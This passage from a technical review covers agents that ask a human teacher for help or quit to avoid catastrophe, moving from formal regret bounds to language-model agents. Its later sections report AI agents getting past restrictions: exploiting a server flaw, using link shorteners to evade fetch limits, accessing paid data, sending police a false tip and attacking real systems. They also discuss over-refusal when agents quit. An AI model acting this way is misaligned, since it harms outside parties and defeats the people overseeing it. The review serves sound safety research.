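Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the teacher's action in situation $x$, and $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between two situations. For example, if ignoring a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe, ignoring an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. The coin-toss example satisfies this local generalization condition, so the condition alone does not make it possible to avoid catastrophe with few queries. Simplicity alone doesn't either, because without local generalization a single wrong action can be fatal however close the known cases are.

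Under both assumptions, the agent can use a simple rule:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action, based on the teacher's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar stored case in which the teacher chose that same action.
3. If this case is farther away than $\epsilon$, the agent asks, does what the teacher would do, and stores the new case. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
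4. The agent also asks at occasional random steps, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

García and Fernández's PI-SRL also treated distant states as unknown, but it measured the distance to the nearest stored state, regardless of the action taken there. Suppose an object is near the edge of a table, and the teacher previously pulled it back when it was 1 cm from its current position and pushed it onwards when it was 30 cm away. If the learning algorithm now proposes a push, PI-SRL would measure 1 cm, whereas an agent that counts only the states where the teacher pushed would measure 30 cm and ask for help.

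The learning algorithm limits how often the agent's action differs from the teacher's, and the distance rule limits how much harm each difference can do. A wrong action adds at most $L\epsilon$ to the risk at that step. If safety can change by at most 1 percentage point per centimetre and $\epsilon$ is half a centimetre, ten wrong actions add at most 5 percentage points. As $T$ grows, the algorithm reduces $\epsilon$ quickly enough for this total to approach zero, but slowly enough for queries to become rare.

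### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. In a later paper by Plaut and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026), the agent must also earn reward, in an environment with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret now compares the agent's reward on its own path with the teacher's reward on the teacher's path. If the teacher soon reaches a state that always gives the maximum reward, while the agent gets trapped in one that gives none, the agent's regret is nearly $T$.

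The algorithm is the same as the one for avoiding catastrophe. To show that it also earns reward, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. One is the reward the agent loses by acting differently from the teacher in the states the agent reaches. The other is the reward it loses because the teacher would earn less in those states than in the ones the teacher would have reached.

The proof bounds the second part using the fact that the agent never sees its payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Some of these functions represent the chance of moving to a particular set of good states, so the agent must reach such states nearly as often as the teacher. The regret in reward is then at most $T+1$ times the regret for catastrophe, which tends to zero, so the regret in reward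 grows more slowly than $T$.

If $n$ numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of queries grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor in the regret. The table shows what this means for a run of a million steps, ignoring those factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
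|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

The agent needs so many queries because its stored cases have to cover the whole state space, and the number of small regions to cover multiplies with every dimension. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the algorithm uses a loose threshold of $\epsilon = 0.28$, compared with 0.001 in one dimension. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1, a state can count as familiar even when the nearest stored case is more than a quarter of that range away. The regret bound includes a further factor of about 14 from the logarithm, which makes the bound uninformative for ten dimensions and a million steps.

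The paper calls these bounds "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and says that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting with a set of recorded cases could reduce the number of queries considerably. The result is still the first proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an environment with traps and infinitely many states. Unlike Kosoy's agent, however, this agent is only guaranteed to perform nearly as well as its teacher, even if the teacher is mediocre.

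### Golden Handcuffs: imagining a large loss

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses pessimism, rather than a measure of distance, to recognise unfamiliar situations. Its agent considers a very large set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities from experience. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them. It hands over to a teacher when the teacher seems likely to do much better, or when its own worst-case reward is zero.

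The safety proof relies on an imaginary model that matches the real world exactly until some event $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, no experience can count against this model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps the model on its list and avoids being the first to cause $E$, even if nobody ever described $E$ to it. The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. For example, if the agent initially gives the real world a probability of 1% and the imaginary model 0.01%, it needs $\beta = 0.999999$ for the proof to guarantee at most a 1% chance that the agent is the first to cause $E$.

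*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds on this work with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is also possible, where $L$ is large. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it can gain little from trying anything new but could lose a lot. The agent maximises expected reward as usual, and a teacher takes over whenever the expected value falls to $-1$ or below.

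This rule puts a limit on the risk the agent can accept. Let $P$ be the agent's believed probability that every reward from now on will be $-L$. The value $V$ is a weighted average of future rewards, so it is $-L$ in that case and at most 1 otherwise:

$$V \le (1-P)\cdot 1 + P\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)P$$

The right-hand side is $-1$ or less when

$$P \ge \frac{2}{L+1}$$

For $L = 99$, the teacher must therefore take over by the time the believed chance of lasting loss reaches 2%. The handover comes earlier if the agent expects less than the maximum reward. With an expected reward of 0.5 if no lasting loss occurs, it comes at about 1.5%.

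The agent also hands over control at random times, so that it can learn from what its teachers do. At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a teacher at random and follows that teacher for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove one theorem about capability and one about safety. The capability theorem states that, if real rewards are never negative, the agent's prospects are close to or better than those of its best teacher at almost every step. The number of exceptions grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. This theorem compares the agent and its teachers from the agent's current situation, so it would also hold for an agent already stuck in a trap, and any guarantee against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

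According to the safety theorem, the agent's own policy hands over in any situation that a sufficiently short program could single out as new. A consequence is that it never causes an event $E$ before a teacher does, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $E$. Each additional bit doubles the required $L$. Even if $C$ were zero, $L = 99$ would cover only events that a six-bit program can recognise. An event that takes 20 bits would require an $L$ of about a million, and the teacher would then have to take over at a believed risk of 0.0002%.

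A larger $L$ also raises the limit on handovers for safety. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the probability the agent initially gives to the true environment. With $L = 99$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 690,000. This number is finite, so such handovers become rare in the end. The random handovers take longer to fade. With the same $\gamma$, the teachers would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and their share would fall to 1% only after more than 100 trillion steps.

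Ebtekar and Cohen list several limitations. Nobody can run the agent, because its beliefs cover every computable environment and no program can calculate them exactly. Practical versions would need approximations, which the theorems don't cover. The agent also can't tell harmful novelty from harmless, so it may be unable to achieve anything good that its teachers have never achieved. Finally, it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a teacher who then takes over the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem covers this case only if a short enough program could recognise the act of building such a successor.

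### Abstaining when there is no teacher

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies the case where nobody is available to ask and the agent can only commit or abstain. Committing means running an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns 0, and the agent doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

The agent knows that the policy does well in one typical situation. It measures each new situation's distance from that one and assumes that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and the agent's choices do not affect them.

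Liaw and Plaut show that any agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Many standard algorithms fail in this setting because they begin by trying every action once.

No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero if the agent never sees anything familiar. Suppose every situation is at distance $T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose $LT - 1$. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, an agent that commits even once may lose 999. The only safe choice is to abstain throughout, which may forgo 1,000.

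In between, the agent can learn by making mistakes it can afford. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever a situation is farther than $\ln T$ from the typical one, which is about 14 for a million steps. It divides the region inside this limit into small cubes and commits in each cube until the results show that committing there is harmful. For a fixed distribution of situations, the average regret then tends to zero. With $n$ dimensions, the bound is of order

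$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\cdot P(\text{distance} > \ln T)$$

The second term is the reward the agent may give up by abstaining in distant situations. The first term is larger than $T$ until $T$ reaches about 25 million, even in one dimension with the remaining constants set to 1.

The model has no traps, so in a long enough run the agent could recover from any loss. A large loss counts as irreparable only because the run is too short to make up for it. Abstaining must also always be safe, so the model doesn't apply to systems that cannot safely halt.

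### A safe teacher, a measure of similarity and time to ask

All the proofs about asking for help depend on the teacher's safety. Kosoy requires a teacher that never enters a trap, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids only those catastrophes that its teachers avoid. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against the teacher, so their guarantee can hold but be worthless if the teacher is dangerous. If the teacher's actions carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of getting through 32,000 queries without a catastrophe is only 4%. The agent can still have almost no regret, because the teacher acting alone for a million steps would have done even worse. Plaut and colleagues argue that if no almost perfectly safe teacher exists for an application, it may be better to avoid the application. RECREG's theorem has a similar weakness, since it depends on the backup policy's risk.

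The teacher does not have to recognise danger, however. Cohen and Hutter note that a person who watches and intervenes may fail to spot a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but might never carry out such a sequence themselves, which is enough for the proof. But a teacher who is safe when working alone may be less safe after a handover, because the agent has chosen the earlier actions. Ebtekar and Cohen say further study is needed on whether teachers can stay safe in this position.

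The measure of similarity is harder to check. Plaut and colleagues' agent does not need to know $L$, but it needs exact distances on a scale where nearby situations call for similar actions. They say it is an open question whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs provide such a scale. The CoinRun study shows how a scale could fail, because a network that has learned to ignore the coin may place two scenes close together even though the coin is in a different place in each.

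A team can test a distance scale by asking the teacher about pairs of situations that are close on that scale, and checking whether the teacher's action in one would be safe in the other. If 3,000 independent pairs produce no failures, the failure rate for such pairs is probably below 0.1%. This result gives little evidence about kinds of situations missing from the sample. Kosoy's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent don't need distances, but their initial hypotheses must include the true environment.

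Finally, the proofs assume that the teacher acts or answers within the same step, so they don't cover the fallback that a real robot needs while it waits for a person. The teacher may also have to answer too many queries. At five seconds per answer, 32,000 queries would take 44 hours and 530,000 would take about 740, while a million steps at ten a second would take 28 hours without interruptions.

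## Applying the method to language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that generates text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and adds each result to the text the model reads next. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, using a grader's score for each attempt at a task as the reward. An agent learning this way can delete the only copy of a file or send money to a stranger.

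The parts of the loop correspond closely to those for a robot.

| Part | Robot arm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions of the arm and the objects | The transcript: the user's request, the agent's own text and the results of its tool calls |
| Action | A push | A tool call |
| Risk detector | A safety critic that scores the proposed push | A model that reads the transcript and scores the proposed call |
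| Fallback | Pull back, freeze or call a person | Ask the user, switch to read-only work or quit |
| Reset | Put the object back on the table | Restore the test environment and start a new transcript |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already uses such a loop in its own testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

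The household robot needed an automaton to remember whether it had filled the kettle, whereas a language-model agent's transcript records every earlier step. But the transcript contains only what the agent has looked up. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to grant Alice Smith delivery access. If the contact list has two Alice Smiths and the agent has read only the first entry, nothing in the transcript indicates a risk.

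Asking the user suits these agents better than it suits most robots, because an agent can usually pause for hours without the situation getting worse. The exceptions are tasks with a deadline, such as responding to a security breach or trading in a volatile market. While it waits, the agent can continue to gather information through read-only actions. These must be read-only in practice, since opening a web address can trigger an action on the site or pass data to its owner. The agent can also quit, which is equivalent to a robot halting, but it can do so at a bad moment, just as a robot can halt while holding a load. If the agent has deleted the old version of a file but not yet saved the new one, it should finish or undo the change before quitting.

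### What does not carry over

A robot's designers can define a violation as a force above a limit. Language-model agents have no agreed signal of this kind, because a wrong action can look the same as a right one, as when an agent grants access to the wrong one of two people named Alice Smith. Researchers often use another language model to judge violations, which makes the signal an estimate. Narrow definitions are more reliable but miss some violations. Anthropic's classifier checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, and neither definition covers an agent that is allowed to browse but submits a form it should have left alone.

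Language-model agents also lack a trustworthy measure of the distance between situations, which García and Fernández's algorithm and the proofs of Plaut and colleagues both need. Two transcripts may call for opposite actions even though they differ only in whether "test" or "live" comes before "database". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found evidence that relying on resemblance anyway can make agents less safe. Their agents kept notes on how they had completed harmless tasks, and before each new task a program retrieved the three most relevant notes. With no change to the underlying models, notes from harmless web tasks raised the share of harmful browser instructions that GPT-4o carried out from 37% to 50%, and the share that Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out from 17% to 23%.

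Zhao and colleagues found that many of the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe involved notes that were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one, such as how to light something in a kitchen. In a similar experiment that let the notes accumulate during use, they replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to where they had started (38% and 17%). The harm therefore came from the content of the notes rather than the added length.

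The third difference concerns resets. Restoring a test environment undoes only what the agent did inside it. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on a network setting that the agent can't see. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

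### Asking within a fixed budget

Hoque and colleagues gave robots a budget for asking for help and set a threshold to match it. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that a threshold on difficulty works badly when help lasts for a single step. Their agents did household tasks described in text, such as finding an object and bringing it to someone. In the harder set of tasks, the instructions were ambiguous and people could move the objects. A small language model chose the actions, and a stronger version of it could choose the next action on request.

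They first had the agent ask whenever its estimated chance of success was low. One step of help raised the estimate, the agent resumed, the estimate fell and the agent asked again. This is the rapid switching that LazyDAgger was designed to prevent. An estimate of difficulty also leaves out whether help now would lead anywhere better, so Min and colleagues trained a separate model, the helper, to decide when to ask:

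1. Run the agent on 1,000 training tasks while calling for help at random, at rates from never to every step. Count which states follow with help and without it.
2. Train a model to estimate the chance of success from each state.
3. Set a price $r$ for each request, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. Work out the best rule from the stored counts, along with the number of requests it is expected to make. Adjust the price until this number fits the budget.
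4. Train the helper to copy the rule's decisions.

The third step takes minutes and uses no further help, so a team can collect the data once and reuse them for any budget. The principle behind the rule is to ask when

$$p_{\text{help}} - p_{\text{alone}} > r\,(M_{\text{help}} - M_{\text{alone}})$$

where $p$ is the chance of completing the task and $M$ is the expected number of requests from now on, including the present one. Suppose asking now raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 and the expected number of requests from 0.5 to 1.1, because early help makes later help less likely to be necessary. The agent gains 0.3 for 0.6 extra requests, so it should ask if the price is below 0.5. (The published algorithm also weights each request count by the corresponding chance of success.)

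The table gives the results on the ambiguous tasks.

| When the agent asks | Requests per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30% |
| At a random 10% of steps | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| At a random 30% of steps | 2.9 | 50% |
| When success looks unlikely, strict threshold | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| When success looks unlikely, loose threshold | 1.8 | 42.5% |
| Trained helper, high price | 0.4 | 47.5% |
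| Trained helper, medium price | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| Trained helper, low price | 2.2 | 60% |
| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

With the medium penalty for requesting help, one well-timed request per task raised success by 32.5 percentage points, and asking at every step added only 5 more. In one task, the agent kept searching the same room, and two requests were enough to get it out of that loop. On simpler tasks of fetching and placing objects, an average of 1.6 requests raised success from 35% to 60%, the same rate as with help at every step.

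These percentages come from 40 test tasks, so the trained helper's lead is six tasks over random asking and the gap between the helper and constant help is two. The advantage over random asking was smaller when the help was a short search over possible actions instead of a stronger model. The helper then reached 45% with 1.4 requests, and random asking reached 42.5% with the same number. The budget is an average rather than a cap, and with the low penalty for asking, the helper asked twice as often as the calculation had predicted. No person answered any of the requests, and failure meant an unfinished task, so the study gives no direct evidence about preventing harm.

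### Telling an agent to quit

Min and colleagues also tested whether an agent can detect when to give up. They took the lowest estimated chance of success during an attempt and predicted failure if it was below a threshold. For GPT-4o-mini on the ambiguous tasks, 90% of the predictions were correct. An agent that quits on this signal avoids wasted effort, but the signal can miss unsafe tasks because the agent may be likely to complete them.

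Bonagiri and colleagues studied quitting as a safety measure by giving 12 language models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test framework in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and patient records. The user's instructions are well-meant but leave out something important, and the simulated tools behave in ways that make a mistake likely. Each model did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, its instructions did not mention quitting. In the second, it was told it could quit at any time. In the third, it was told it must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely. A language model then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

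On average, merely offering the option raised safety by 0.17, while the explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents tend strongly to carry on unless someone tells them clearly when to stop. The results differed greatly between models, as these five show.

| Model | Safety without and with the instruction | Helpfulness without and with it | Tasks quit |
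|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety, and some hardly ever quit. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, which was possible only because its helpfulness score was already low, at about 1 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. GPT-5 was nearly as safe while quitting 12% of tasks, and it was almost twice as helpful. So a high quit rate may partly reflect that a model can't find a safe way to do the task.

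All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. A more lasting limitation is that every task contained a planted risk, so the study can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon harmless work. Taken literally, the instruction would stop nearly all work, because an agent can rarely rule out every negative consequence. The judge, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the models tested, and its scores miss any kind of harm it fails to recognize.

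### Agents that worked around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident in which Claude should have stopped but did not: it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and the incidents significantly less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

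A restriction such as a payment page is an unusually clear signal to hand over. The agent can notice it without estimating rare harm, and no one has to answer within seconds. The natural fallback is to report that the data cost money and ask whether to pay. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports Anthropic's explanation that its alignment training, which is meant to teach models to behave as intended, is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. It also says that one agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and that Anthropic found the problems in a review that began in July.

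Recognising the danger may not be enough either. After the earlier break-ins, Anthropic edited a transcript to include stronger hints that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that harm had become more likely but attacked anyway, although models did try to stop the task in some of the original incidents. In robotics terms, the detector worked to some extent in the edited transcript, but no handover followed. A separate program that blocks the call would not depend on the agent deciding to stop.

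Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. This protects outside websites even from kinds of harm that no detector can yet recognise. But the evaluations no longer show how agents behave on live sites, so a team that does this needs realistic copies of websites, including ones with fees and access limits.

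### Training an agent to ask selectively

Min and colleagues showed with their helper that training can make an agent ask rarely and at useful moments, at least in one small family of tasks. But the helper's reward counts only success and a penalty for each request, so it gives an agent no reason to ask before working around a fee. Suppose the workaround succeeds 90% of the time, asking succeeds 60% of the time because the user may refuse to pay, and each request subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The workaround is then worth 0.9 and asking is worth 0.5, and the agent would still choose the workaround if there were no penalty for asking.

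The reward therefore has to include the harm. If the workaround causes a violation half the time, the penalty for a violation must exceed 0.8 before asking becomes the better choice. If the grader notices only one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 3.2. With a penalty that large, the agent will also start asking before harmless actions that the grader sometimes marks as violations. Penalizing requests more heavily would reduce those questions, but it would bring back the incentive to avoid handovers when they are needed. Most of the difficulty comes from the missing violation signal.

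The choice of training tasks matters as much as the reward. An agent can do well by always asking if every task hides a risk, as in ToolEmu, while asking has only drawbacks if no task does. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest both effects, though they changed the agents' notes rather than training the models. Notes from harmless tasks made agents more willing to carry out harmful instructions. Adding notes about refusals reduced this but made the agents refuse harmless requests too. A training set needs both risky tasks and harmless ones that closely resemble them. For example, a risky task could use a contact list with two people called Alice Smith, and its harmless counterpart a list with only one.

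The training data also needs to include situations that go wrong. When Min and colleagues trained a helper only on the states that the best rule passes through, it asked far too often in other states. On tasks that led outside the recorded states, it made 3.4 requests and succeeded 29% of the time, while a helper trained on every recorded state made 0.8 requests and succeeded 49% of the time. In this case, narrow training data caused the excessive asking.

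For a few actions, a team can avoid the problem by using a fixed rule instead of training the agent to decide when to ask. The rule can require the user's approval for every payment, every deletion without a backup and every form sent to a public authority, however confident the agent is. The user then answers some unnecessary questions, but only about actions on the list. The agent still has to learn when to ask about other actions, and because real risks are rare there, most of its questions will be unnecessary too. A useful test is to record how often the user's answer changes what the agent does next, separately for risky tasks and their harmless counterparts. An agent that has learned to ask selectively should ask which Alice is meant when there are two, and open the door without asking when there is only one.
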